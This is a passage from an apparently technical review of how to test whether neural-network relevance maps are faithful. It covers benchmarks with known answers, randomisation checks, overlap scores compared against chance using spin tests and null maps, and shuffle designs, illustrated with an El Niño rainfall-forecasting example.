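Finally, they scored each method by how well its map correlated with the true contributions across the 458 cells. Input times gradient, integrated gradients and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation all averaged about 0.8. Occlusion, which sets one cell at a time to zero and records how much the output changes, also averaged about 0.8. The gradient averaged about zero, as did SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input.

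Mamalakis and colleagues point out that gradients scored poorly because the benchmark's correct answer is a set of contributions to the output, which gradients do not measure, and not because the method is faulty. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule did have a fault. In one example it gave positive relevance to the whole Atlantic, which was lowering the output. When they applied the rule to a linear model, it marked only the cells with positive contributions, so a test on such a simple model would have missed the problem.

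### Circles and squares

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) introduced a benchmark for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect shapes. Each image was 65 pixels wide and contained circles and squares of various sizes, and the network had to decide which shape covered more pixels. After training on 450,000 images, it classified just over 99% of 50,000 new images correctly. If the baseline is a blank image, every circle pixel counts towards the answer "circles" and every square pixel counts against it.

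The best method was a composite form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses the alpha-1-beta-0 rule in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the later layers. The methods that had done best on the synthetic ocean mostly got the signs right, but their maps were speckled. One likely cause is gradient shattering, in which the gradients of neighbouring pixels in a deep network vary almost like random noise.

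| Method | Correlation with truth, synthetic ocean | Correlation with truth, circles and squares |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients, basic propagation rule | about 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Deep SHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values) | not tested | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 rule | about 0.6 in one example, ignoring signs | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Composite propagation rule | not tested | 0.8 to 0.9 |

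The figures for circles and squares come from individual example images, though Mamalakis and colleagues found the same order across many samples.

They also changed how the images were encoded. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the shapes became 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer so that every prediction stayed the same. The maps from input times gradient, integrated gradients and most of the propagation rules changed completely, with relevance on the outlines of the shapes and none inside them. Radke and colleagues found the same zero-input artefact in their humidity maps. It affected the composite rule too, so that rule's high score holds only for one encoding of the images.

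Later researchers used the same idea as these two benchmarks but ranked the methods differently. When Higgs and colleagues compared gradients with a separate reference suited to them, gradients did well. Tests on brain scans and photographs produced still other rankings. One result from the benchmarks is also puzzling. On the synthetic ocean, even the best maps had a correlation of only 0.8 with the truth, although the network matched the target almost perfectly.

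### Neighbouring cells that carry the same information

Part of the answer is probably that neighbouring patches of ocean have nearly the same temperature, so a network can use either one. Suppose two adjacent cells, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and the true target is just $x_1$. Three networks learn three different rules:

| Network | Rule | Variance explained | Contributions when both cells are at +1 |
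|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1$ | 100% | 1 and 0 |
| B | $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | 99.5% | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| C | $1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$ | 99.5% | 1.5 and −0.5 |

Networks B and C are each wrong by half the difference between the cells. That difference has a variance of only 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.02, so the error has a variance of 0.005. No ordinary accuracy test would separate the three networks, but their maps give the second cell zero, positive and negative relevance, respectively. Each map correctly describes its network, but a forecaster who concluded from network C's map that warmth in the second cell makes winters drier would be wrong about the climate.

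Researchers have since extended the synthetic ocean to measure this effect. They made nine versions with progressively stronger correlations by adding more of a pattern in which all the cells rise and fall together. For each version, they made training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 maps. On each set they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for a total of 360 networks. They then compared the networks' explanation maps with the true contributions and with one another.

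Stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement with the truth. With 1,000 training maps, the average rose at first, perhaps because smoother oceans made the task easier. But the agreement became much more variable, especially from the sixth version onwards, so the explanation map from any one network could be very good or very poor. With a million training maps, this spread nearly disappeared. Climate scientists working from observations are close to the 1,000-map case, since 150 years of monthly data provide only 1,800 maps.

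Two results suggest that the spread came from differences between the networks rather than from the attribution methods. Measures of faithfulness, which check whether changing high-scoring cells changes the output most, stayed about the same as correlation increased. Agreement with the truth improved substantially when the researchers summed the scores over two-by-two blocks of cells. In the example above, the two contributions add up to 1 in every network, so summing them removes the disagreement. They got almost identical results when they calculated Shapley values for whole blocks directly, which they would not have expected if correlation had corrupted the scores of single cells.

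Summing over blocks helps only when the interchangeable cells are next to each other. If the Indian Ocean warms whenever the Pacific does, one network can rely on the Pacific and another on the Indian Ocean, and their explanations will still differ after summing over small blocks. The block size can also change the result. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* examined FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog, and found that its explanations depended heavily on how the grid cells were grouped. The study recommends comparing several groupings, because where they agree and disagree gives information about the scale of the patterns the network has learned.

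Correlation can also mislead researchers who use relevance maps to choose inputs. Higgs and colleagues warn that a network may stay accurate after researchers discard the low-scoring inputs, even if the inputs they keep are not the real drivers but only correlated with them.

### Brain scans with a known source

Results from artificial maps may not carry over to real data. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, avoided this problem by keeping real brain scans unaltered and constructing only the prediction target. They used scans of about 45,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and trained networks to predict quantities that depended on known parts of the brain.

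The simplest of these targets was a measurement of one structure, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. The researchers subtracted the part of each measurement that they could predict from patterns shared across other brain measurements, because brain measurements vary together with head size, age and scanner. Without this step, a network could estimate the size of the hippocampus from the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, and a map that highlighted the ventricles would be correct. To confirm that only local information remained, the researchers removed the target structure from the scans, and the variance explained fell to about zero.

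They also invented two "diseases", each defined by a high value in one region and a low value in another. In another test, they trained a network to predict the total amount of white matter damage in the brain, and they had an outline of each person's lesions. They scored each map mainly by the share of its total relevance that fell inside the correct region.

Grad-CAM often missed the region completely. Layer-wise relevance propagation, with its standard sets of rules, spread relevance over large areas that carried no information about the target, and seemed to assign more of it to high-contrast structures such as the ventricles. SmoothGrad was the most reliable method. On ordinary photographs, the same software produced roughly the opposite ranking.

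SmoothGrad had scored about zero on the synthetic ocean, but that benchmark tested signed contributions, while this one tested only location. A gradient can be large in the right place without equalling the contribution there. The mixed results for layer-wise relevance propagation are harder to explain, because one of the rule sets that failed on brain scans is nearly the same as the composite rule that performed best on circles and squares. The basic rule did well on the scans, so Siegel and colleagues blame the rule sets, which other researchers had tuned on photographs, rather than the method itself.

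They treat all relevance outside the target structure as an error by the tool, which is a little too strict. Suppose some scanners make the whole image brighter, and the target is the true intensity of the putamen, a structure deep in the brain. A network could correct for the scanner by subtracting the brightness of nearby tissue. The network would then be using that tissue, even though the tissue alone contains no information about the target and removing the putamen would still reduce accuracy to zero. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. But a suppressor should also have appeared in the SmoothGrad maps of the same networks, and those maps were concentrated on the right structures, so most of the stray relevance was probably an artefact.

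The choice of explanation tool can reverse a scientific finding. Siegel and colleagues applied explanation tools to a network that estimates people's age from brain scans, and compared patients with multiple sclerosis with healthy people. The ventricles mattered more in the patients according to layer-wise relevance propagation, but less according to SmoothGrad.

### Features that stand out

An attribution method can also find the right region just because it stands out in the image. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attribution methods respond to this or to what a network has learned. The study used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three training sets. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so a network could use it as a shortcut for telling them apart. In the second, it appeared on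 half of each, so it was no help in telling them apart. The third had no watermarks.

The networks trained on the first set learned the shortcut. The researchers measured performance as the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. That chance was 92% when the watermark was still associated with dogs and 79% when it appeared equally often on both animals. The networks trained on the second set scored about 89% in both cases. A useful explanation should therefore have distinguished between the two groups of networks.

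The five methods tested, which included integrated gradients and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, barely distinguished networks that had learned from informative watermarks from those that had learned from uninformative ones. In all three groups of networks, the watermarked area received about twice the average relevance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this score, depending on the method, while whether the network had learned from informative or uninformative watermarks accounted for only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all, also highlighted the watermark.

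Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend more on salience, meaning how strongly a feature stands out, than on how useful the feature is for the task. They found the same pattern when they brightened or darkened whole photographs of animals and vehicles. They also repeated the watermark experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that high numbers meant dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but two of the methods now gave the watermark less relevance than the same area without it. This is probably related to the baseline, since zero now meant white instead of black.

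These results don't show that the maps were unfaithful in every case. A network trained on uninformative watermarks may have learned to subtract them from the picture, which would make the watermark a suppressor. Even the networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half of the test pictures had one (87%, down from 90%), so the watermark affected their output. The researchers also used absolute values, which don't show whether the watermark pushed the answer towards "dog" or "cat". A signed comparison might have separated the groups better. They tested only one type of network, with the methods' default settings.

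The result still undermines the common practice of inferring what a network has learned from where its relevance falls, for example a shortcut from relevance on a watermark, or a disease from relevance on a tumour. In this experiment, relevance fell on the watermark in all three groups of networks, but only one group had learned the shortcut. El Niño is a large patch of very warm water, so it stands out just as a watermark does. The rainfall forecaster can check for this by treating the map of temperature anomalies as a relevance map. If the anomaly map matches the Niño3.4 region as well as the network's relevance map does, the match gives no evidence about what the network learned.

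### Randomising the network's weights

Known-answer tests take a lot of work. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) proposed a check that takes much less. A network's weights store what it has learned. The researcher computes a map for the trained network, replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers, and computes the map again. The researcher then randomises the layer below, and so on down to the input, measuring how closely each new map resembles the original. If the map hardly changes, it can't be describing what the network learned.

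Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but some popular methods failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network. Its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the upper layers, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

However, a method that produced random noise from the network's weights would pass this test perfectly, because each new set of weights would give a completely different map. Binder and colleagues made this objection in 2023 in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They also showed that a correct map should sometimes stay partly the same. When only the upper layers are randomized, the lower layers still respond to the same features as before, and the features with the strongest responses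 tend to keep influencing the output. Binder and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't rank methods by how much their maps change.

Grad-CAM's record supports them. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) still recommend it partly because it passes this check, but Siegel and colleagues found that it often failed to locate the right part of the brain. The check can therefore detect a method whose explanations don't depend on what the network learned, but it can't show that a method is accurate.

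Randomizing the network also remains useful as a control. In an El Niño autumn, an input-times-gradient map of a rainfall network with completely random weights will still tend to have large values in the tropical Pacific, because the formula multiplies the gradient by the temperature anomaly, which is large there. The forecaster can compute maps for, say, 20 untrained copies of the network and check how well they match the Niño3.4 region. Only a better match than these from the trained network could be due to training. The compound-flood study used untrained copies similarly.

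### When maps disagree

When two relevance maps disagree, a forecaster's next step depends on whether the maps came from different methods or different networks. Methods applied to the same network can disagree because they measure different quantities, use different baselines or contain faults. If the same method gives different maps for two networks, the networks may have learned different rules, in which case both maps may be correct.

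Re Depaolini and Hasson measured the second kind of disagreement. They trained networks to predict how authentic people would find 1,367 AI-generated images. For each of six existing image networks with different designs, they kept the main part fixed and trained a small prediction stage on top of it ten times, with different random starting weights and data splits. Retraining the same design gave similar Grad-CAM maps, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. The maps would probably be less similar if the whole network were retrained, because the features beneath the prediction stage would also change.

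Agreement between designs was much weaker, even when they predicted equally well. Grad-CAM maps from different designs had low to moderate correlations. Another method, which covers small squares of the image and records the change in the prediction, produced maps with correlations near zero for almost every pair of designs. Some of this disagreement reflected real differences between the networks. Two of the six designs mostly tracked image quality, which people's authenticity ratings closely follow. After the researchers statistically removed the effect of quality, these two predicted almost nothing about authenticity, while the other four still predicted a little.

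Re Depaolini and Hasson call this non-identifiability, meaning that the predictions alone do not show which explanation is right. A good prediction of human ratings is compatible with many accounts of what people look at, just as a good rainfall forecast is compatible with networks A, B and C. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that maps from successful models are weak evidence about how people judge images. The same caution applies to a forecaster who wants to learn about the ocean from a single network.

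Using several methods and several training runs can separate the sources of disagreement. The forecaster should begin with methods that did well on a known-answer problem whose correlations, network type and amount of data resemble those of the real problem. Methods that give nearly the same map by design, such as input times gradient and the basic propagation rule in a ReLU network, should count as one method. Methods that need a baseline should all use the same one.

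The forecaster can then train the rainfall network ten times from different starting weights, preferably with a second network design too, and keep every run that reaches similar accuracy. Suppose the share of relevance inside the Niño3.4 region averages 40% across the ten maps from one method but ranges from 10% to 70%. Showing only the 70% map would give a false picture, and showing only the average map would hide the disagreement between runs. The forecaster should report all ten values, or at least the average and range, for each method.

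How much the spread matters depends on the question. A region that appears in the maps of only three of ten equally accurate networks is weak evidence for a claim about the climate. When deciding whether to use a particular network, that network's own map matters more than the average of all ten, which may not describe any of them. Close agreement doesn't settle either question, because ten networks trained on the same decades can all learn the same shortcut, and several methods can all highlight the same bright patch of ocean.

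## Measuring overlap with the physical region against chance

Once the forecaster has a relevance map from a method that works, the remaining step is to decide whether the map matches the El Niño region. Researchers often do this by eye. To measure it, they need a score for the overlap and a baseline, which is the score a map unrelated to the region would get. Many studies report the overlap score without the baseline.

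### Five ways to score the overlap

Let $R_i$ be the relevance of cell $i$, and let $G$ be the set of cells in the region. The simplest measure is the share of relevance inside the region:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} R_i}{\sum_{i} R_i}$$

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) proposed this measure under the name relevance mass accuracy. It requires non-negative scores. Suppose the only score inside the region is +3 and the scores outside are +4 and −6. The total is 1, so the share inside the region is a meaningless 300%. Dropping the negative score gives 3/7, or 43%, while taking absolute values gives 3/13, or 23%. The forecaster should choose between these options before seeing the map. The CLEVR-XAI study tried ten ways of making scores positive and reported the best one for each attribution method. That is suitable for comparing methods,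 but it would make the evidence for a claim about a single network look stronger than it is.

If a relevance map combines several variables or channels, the result also depends on whether the researcher adds them before or after taking absolute values. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, reconstructed photographs of animals from the channels inside image classifiers. The channels that favoured a class and those that opposed it both reproduced much of the background, but their signed sum was far more concentrated on the animal. These were not relevance maps, but taking absolute values before adding the channels would hide the same kind of cancellation in a relevance map.

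The pointing score is the fraction of maps whose highest-scoring cell is inside the region. Top-k overlap uses more of each map. It is the fraction of the $k$ highest-scoring cells that are inside the region, where $k$ is the number of cells in the region.

Intersection over union takes the set $T$ of cells above a threshold and divides the number of cells in both $T$ and $G$ by the number in either. This penalises a map that leaves part of the region blank, but *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) points out that a good map need not cover a whole object, because the model may need only a few informative parts. If all the relevance falls evenly on a quarter of the region, the share of relevance inside the region is 100% but the intersection over union is 25%.

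Map correlation suits a reference that has a size and sign in every cell, such as an adjoint sensitivity. It ignores overall scale, so a network whose sensitivities were all double the reference values would still score a perfect 1.

| Measure | Negative scores | Larger region | Blurred map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share inside | The researcher must remove them first | Raises the chance score | Relevance leaks out, especially from small regions |
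| Pointing score | No effect | Raises the chance score | Little effect unless the peak moves across the boundary |
| Top-k overlap | Rank last, so rarely count | Raises the chance score | Mostly affects cells near the boundary |
| Intersection over union | Fall below a positive threshold | Raises the chance score | Changes the highlighted area, so the threshold matters more |
| Map correlation | Count in full | No simple effect | Makes large chance correlations more common |

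### Allowing for the size of the region

A large region will contain a lot of relevance by chance. If relevance were spread evenly over every cell, a region covering 30% of the map would hold 30% of it. Dividing the observed share by the region's share of the map gives the enrichment, which is 1 when the region holds exactly the share expected from its size. Suppose the forecaster's El Niño region covers 100 of the 1,000 ocean cells (10%) and holds 35% of the relevance. The enrichment is 35/10, or 3.5.

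This correction can change how a published result looks. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* reports top-k overlap for three sets of images in which people outlined the relevant area. The last column below shows its scores for one network, DenseNet-121, using integrated gradients, divided by the average outlined area.

| Images | Outlined share of image | Top-k overlap | Enrichment |
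|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 29.7% | 35.7% | 1.2 |
| Lung infections | 18.1% | 21.1% | 1.2 |
| Collapsed lungs | 1.4% | 3.2% | 2.3 |

The collapsed lungs have the highest enrichment, even though their raw scores are very low and the pet photographs have the highest raw scores. The study also proposes a score that averages the share of positive relevance inside the outline with the share of negative relevance outside it. Grad-CAM produces no negative relevance, so it can score at most 0.5, and the study sets Grad-CAM's baseline at zero. But an even map would score half the fraction of the image inside the outline, which is 0.149 for the pets. Grad-CAM scored between 0.155 and 0.225, so some networks barely beat an even map.

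Small outlines also put coarse methods at a disadvantage. The average collapsed-lung outline covers 709 pixels, but one Grad-CAM cell covers 1,024 when the network's last grid is 7 × 7, so even a perfect Grad-CAM map would extend beyond the outline.

### Comparing the network with simpler maps

An enrichment above 1 may not reflect anything the network learned. Lungs fill the middle of a chest X-ray, for example, so any map that favours the middle will beat a uniform one. In a square picture, a map that fades steadily from the centre to the edges puts about 24% of its total in a central square covering 10% of the picture, which gives an enrichment of 2.4 even though the map contains no information about the picture. Researchers who work with centred photographs or scans should therefore score a centre-weighted map too.

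The forecaster also needs scores for the two controls used earlier, untrained copies of the network and the map of temperature anomalies with their signs removed. Suppose the untrained copies average 20% inside the El Niño region and the anomaly map has 33%. The trained network's 35% is well above the untrained copies' score but barely above the anomaly map's, so most of the match could come from the warm water having large anomalies. For photographs and other images with sharp boundaries, the output of an edge filter can serve as a similar control.

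### Why smooth maps match by chance

These comparisons don't show how much a score could vary by chance, and scores for smooth maps can vary a lot. Neighbouring cells in a smooth map have similar relevance, so if one cell of a high-relevance patch falls in the region, many of the others probably will too. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they test whether two brain maps match, such as maps of gene activity and cortical thickness.

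*Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* (Koussis, Pang and colleagues, 2025) explains the effect in terms of sample size. If two unrelated maps have $N$ independent cells, their correlation has mean zero and variance $1/N$. With 200 cells, the standard deviation is 0.07, and an ordinary test treats any correlation beyond about ±0.14 as significant at the 5% level. Smoothness reduces the number of independent values. NiSpace's *Null map performance*, a benchmark for brain-mapping software, estimates that maps as smooth as real brain data have roughly 10 independent values, whether the brain is divided into 70 areas or 400.

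With 10 independent values, the standard deviation is about 0.32, so unrelated maps would pass the ±0.14 threshold about two times in three. Similarly, in the benchmark, a test that shuffled areas independently gave significant results for 60% to 70% of unrelated pairs, when the rate should have been 5%. A finer grid would make this worse by adding cells without adding much information. *Adolescent Tuning of Association Cortex in Human Structural Brain Networks* notes that the number of areas is arbitrary, and reports both the ordinary p-value and one that allows for smoothness.

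The usual remedy is the spin test. The researcher projects the brain's folded surface onto a sphere, rotates it by a random angle, projects it back and recalculates the match. Many rotations give a null distribution, the range of scores expected if the map had no connection to the reference. *Women’s neuroplasticity during gestation, childbirth and postpartum* applied the test to regions by averaging the differences in the cortex within each of seven brain networks, then rotating the map of differences 1,000 times while the networks stayed in place. For flat maps, *Human connectome topology directs cortical traveling waves and shapes frequency gradients* uses random shifts followed by random rotations, and fills the gaps by reflecting the map at its border.

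### A worked example

Suppose for simplicity that the forecaster's ocean has no land or edges. The forecaster shifts the relevance map by 199 random amounts, keeping the El Niño region in place, and calculates the share inside the region each time. In 12 of the shifted copies, the region holds at least 35% of the relevance. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + 12}{1 + 199} = \frac{13}{200} = 0.065$$

The added ones count the unshifted map as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value is never zero. *Integrating brainstem and cortical functional architectures* uses the same rule with 10,000 rotations, so its smallest possible p-value is 0.0001. With 199 shifts, the smallest is 0.005.

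If the forecaster treats the cells as independent, the probability that at least 35 of the 100 highest-scoring cells fall in the region by chance, when 10 would be expected, is about 2 × 10⁻¹³. This calculation assumes that 100 separate cells land at random, but the real map has a few large patches, and one of them lands in the region by chance fairly often.

A p-value of 0.065 doesn't show that the match is a coincidence. With only 199 shifts, it has a standard error of about 0.017, so more shifts could move it to either side of 0.05. The forecaster should report the enrichment and the p-value together, and also run the test on the anomaly map, which could easily pass too.

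### Choosing a fair set of null maps

A null map should be as smooth as the original, and rotation doesn't always ensure this. In *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025) generated 1,000 random maps at each of six levels of smoothness and tested unrelated pairs. On a true sphere, the false positive rate was the correct 5% at every level. On the brain's folded surface, the rate was higher, and the excess grew with smoothness, because flattening the folds onto a sphere distorts distances. Discarding the worst 77.5% of rotations brought the rate back to 5%, but Bazinet and colleagues warn that this makes the test more likely to miss real matches.

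The Earth is nearly a sphere, so climate maps avoid that distortion, but they have gaps. A rotation could move the tropical Pacific onto Asia, much as the spin test moves the part of the brain's surface without cortex onto the rest of the map. It could also move the Pacific to the Arctic, where temperatures vary differently. The forecaster could allow only east–west shifts within the tropics and reject positions that are mostly land, but this leaves few distinct positions to test.

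Koussis and colleagues construct new maps instead. They split a map into wave-like patterns, from coarse to fine, and randomly mix patterns of about the same wavelength. The new map is as smooth as the original, but its patches have different positions and shapes. A researcher can do something similar for a flat image by randomising the phases of its Fourier transform. Koussis and colleagues report that their method gives the correct rate of false positives over a wide range of smoothness, while older methods gave 2 to 10 times too many on very smooth maps.

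NiSpace's benchmark found that all the methods it tested gave too many false positives on the smoothest maps, and it cites the same finding from Markello and Misic (2021), who compared ten methods. It also found that null maps designed for smooth data gave too many false positives on maps with no smoothness. This matters because some attribution methods produce speckled maps. A researcher should measure a map's smoothness before choosing the null maps, and test the procedure on random maps of similar smoothness.

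When each example has its own region, such as an outline of each storm, a researcher can also pair each storm's relevance map with the outline of a different storm. If the mismatched pairs overlap almost as well as the true ones, the overlap mostly reflects where storms usually appear in the picture. This approach resembles the SPICE test, which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania developed to compare two kinds of brain scan using separate maps for each person. SPICE makes no assumptions about spatial structure.

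### Bubbles in the early universe

A cosmology study shows how much a comparison by eye can leave unresolved. Light from the first stars ionised the surrounding hydrogen in growing bubbles, releasing electrons. Moving electrons in these bubbles scatter the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and slightly change its temperature, which is called the kinetic Sunyaev-Zel'dovich (kSZ) effect. In *Machine Learning-Driven Analysis of kSZ Maps to Predict CMB Optical Depth τ*, Farhadi Khouzani, Shaw and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated maps of this effect to estimate the optical depth τ, which measures how many free electrons lie along the line of sight. They ran 1,000 simulations and kept 150 for testing. On those 150, the network explained 93% of the variation in τ.

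They then applied integrated gradients to two test maps, one with low τ and one with high τ. The highest scores followed the sharp edges of the bubbles, and the method also highlighted extended structures. They concluded that this "confirms that it has learned a physical mapping" from the arrangement of the bubbles to τ.

The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The study gives no overlap score or comparison with chance, and it identifies the bubble edges as places of high contrast in the input, so an edge filter would find them too. Part of the network was also pretrained on ordinary photographs, and the researchers retrained only the last one or two blocks of that part on simulations. Most of its layers therefore kept filters learned from photographs, which commonly respond to edges. The physical argument is also incomplete. Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues say that the contrast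 at the edges contributes most to τ, but τ adds up all the free electrons along the line of sight, including those in the middle of a bubble.

The simulations record when each part of the gas became ionised, which makes a much better test possible. The researchers could calculate the bubble edges from that record, without using the temperature map, and measure top-k overlap on all 150 test maps. They could compare this overlap with that of an edge filter, the network before training on any simulations, and a copy trained on randomly reassigned values of τ. They could use the bubble edges from other simulations with similar τ as null maps. Each simulation has different starting conditions, so those edges would be about as smooth but in unrelated places.

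If the trained network did clearly better than all of these, that would be good evidence that learning to estimate τ had directed it to the bubble edges. Showing that it had learned the physics would require a further test, such as running it on simulated universes with the same τ but different bubble sizes. A network that had only learned which bubble sizes usually go with which τ would give wrong estimates on this test.

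*Coupled Physics-Gated Adaptation* (Eftekharifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about 3D printing. The researchers' network predicts how completely the material in a printed object has hardened, and they take its focus on the boundaries between material and empty space as strong visual evidence that it uses the physics. But those boundaries are also edges in the input images, which a network might focus on without using the physics. The researchers also rejected a slightly more accurate network, partly because they found its decisions opaque. The chosen network's sensible-looking maps are therefore not fully independent evidence, since interpretability helped determine the choice.

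### Averaging many maps

Researchers often publish a composite, the average of many relevance maps, because single maps are noisy. Suppose each year's map has a signal of 0.2 across the El Niño region, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 that is independent from year to year. The noise hides the signal in a single map, but averaging 100 maps reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.1, so the region stands out.

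That composite is good evidence of a weak but consistent response. It doesn't show that El Niño explains any particular year's forecast, since most of the relevance in each map is noise. If the network relies on the Pacific in half the years and the Indian Ocean in the other half, the composite highlights both, even though the network never relies on both in the same year. The forecaster should therefore report the spread of scores for single maps alongside the composite's score.

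Composites should also be compared with baselines that are themselves composites, because an average of anomaly maps from El Niño years will show El Niño whatever the network does. For the shift test, the forecaster should shift all the maps by the same amount before averaging. Shifting each map separately would scatter their patches and produce nearly flat null composites, so almost any structure the real maps shared would look significant.

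### When relevance falls outside the region

In the forecaster's map, 65% of the relevance lies outside the El Niño region. This relevance could be an artefact, a shortcut or a real influence that the reference region leaves out. Errors were easier to recognise in the CLEVR-XAI study, which used artificial scenes of simple objects on a plain grey surface, with questions such as what material a certain sphere is made of. The background contained no useful information by design, so relevance there was a mistake. The study scored maps against an outline of the correct object and a wider outline of all the objects. We can also score the forecaster's map against a narrow and a wide reference, such as the Niño3.4 region and the whole tropical Pacific, but we can't assume that the rest of the ocean is irrelevant.

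If a patch of the Indian Ocean scores highly, the forecaster can check whether it also does so in retrained networks, then swap its temperatures between years, as in permutation importance. If accuracy doesn't fall, the patch may be an artefact or redundant. If accuracy falls, the network uses the patch, and the forecaster can test whether it still predicts rainfall in decades or climate simulations not used to find it. A link that was only a coincidence of the training years would probably not hold in that data. If the link does hold, the forecaster can warm only that patch in a climate model and see whether the region's rainfall changes.

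The networks for detecting collapsed lungs need the same kind of follow-up. DenseNet-121 ranked a random patient with the condition above one without it 86% of the time, yet nearly all of its highest-scoring pixels fell outside the doctors' outlines. It may have relied on tubes that doctors had inserted as treatment, which would be a shortcut, or it may have relied on the heart being shifted to one side, a real sign of some collapsed lungs that the outlines leave out. X-rays taken before treatment would help separate these explanations, because they would show the shifted heart but not the tube.

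## Designing a shuffle that removes one kind of structure

A full shuffle of the ocean maps can show that the rainfall network depends on where the values are, but it destroys every kind of arrangement at once, including the location of the warm water, its shape, and the contrast between oceans. To find out which of these the network used, the forecaster needs a shuffle that destroys one and preserves the rest.

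### Position and relation

When a model loses accuracy under a shuffle, researchers often say that it relies on spatial structure. This can mean that the model uses the values at particular places (absolute position) or that it uses relations between cells, such as whether warm cells lie next to one another.

A strip of four cells is enough to show the difference. Let the values be 2, 2, 0 and 0, and let the last cell adjoin the first, as on a circle of latitude. Consider three rules:

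- The mean rule is $(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)/4$.
- The position rule is $3x_1 + x_2$.
- The relation rule is $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4 + x_4x_1$, which is large when warm cells are neighbours.

| Strip | Mean rule | Position rule | Relation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Shifted by one cell: 0, 2, 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Warm cells separated: 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Average over all shuffles | 1 | 4 | 2.7 |

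No shuffle can change the mean. The position rule does change, although it uses no relation between cells: each cell adds its own amount, whatever the others contain. Its average over all shuffles is easy to derive. Take any weighted sum of $n$ values with fixed weights $w_i$, and let $\pi$ be a random shuffle. Each value is equally likely to land in cell $i$, so the average value there is the mean of the whole map, $\bar{x}$. Therefore

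$$E\Big[\sum_i w_i x_{\pi(i)}\Big] = \sum_i w_i \bar{x} = n\,\bar{w}\,\bar{x}$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the mean weight. For the strip this gives 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. On average, then, the output after a shuffle depends only on the mean of the map, and everything the weights had picked out is gone.

A single shuffle can give a result far from that average. The variance is $\sum_i (w_i-\bar{w})^2 \sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2/(n-1)$. For the strip, this is 6 × 4/3 = 8, so the standard deviation is about 2.8. If all the weights are equal, the variance is zero because the rule is then a multiple of the mean.

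An ordinary linear regression can therefore lose a lot of accuracy under a full shuffle, and so can a rainfall network that only adds up the temperatures in the Niño3.4 region. This means a large loss of accuracy doesn't show that a network recognises the shape of El Niño, or any other shape. The second row of the table suggests a better test for that, since moving the whole strip along by one cell changes the position rule's output but not the relation rule's.

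### What each shuffle keeps

The table below lists the main options. The last one produces new values, so it is not strictly a shuffle, but it serves the same purpose.

| Shuffle | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | The set of values in each map | Absolute position and relations between cells |
| Within blocks | The set of values in each block, and so the coarse layout | Fine arrangement inside each block |
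| Whole blocks moved | Fine arrangement inside each block | Coarse layout and relations across block edges |
| Within rings or zones | The set of values in each ring or zone | Arrangement inside the ring or zone |
| Whole-field shift | Relations between cells, except at the edges | Absolute position |
| Swap between examples | Each map, complete | The link between a map and its label or its other inputs |
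| Same location exchanged among examples of one class | The distribution of values at each location in each class | Relations between locations within a class |
| Fourier-phase randomisation | The power spectrum, which fixes the average relation between pairs of cells | Absolute position, more complex relations, and the original set of values |

The two block shuffles have opposite effects, and reports that mention only "patch shuffling" don't make clear which one the researchers used. If the maps are 40 cells by 25, blocks of 5 by 5 divide each map into 40 pieces. Shuffling cells within each block scrambles the fine detail of El Niño but leaves its warm patch in the right part of the Pacific. Moving whole blocks keeps the small-scale temperature gradients within them but scatters the warm patch across the globe. It also creates unrealistic sharp edges where unrelated blocks meet.

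*Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information* (2020) applied the full shuffle and the within-block shuffle, with blocks as small as 2 by 2, to the feature maps inside image networks. Each feature map got its own random shuffle. If the forecaster likewise shuffles input variables such as temperature and salinity separately, the shuffle also destroys the relation between them at each location. To test arrangement alone, the forecaster should move all the variables in a cell together.

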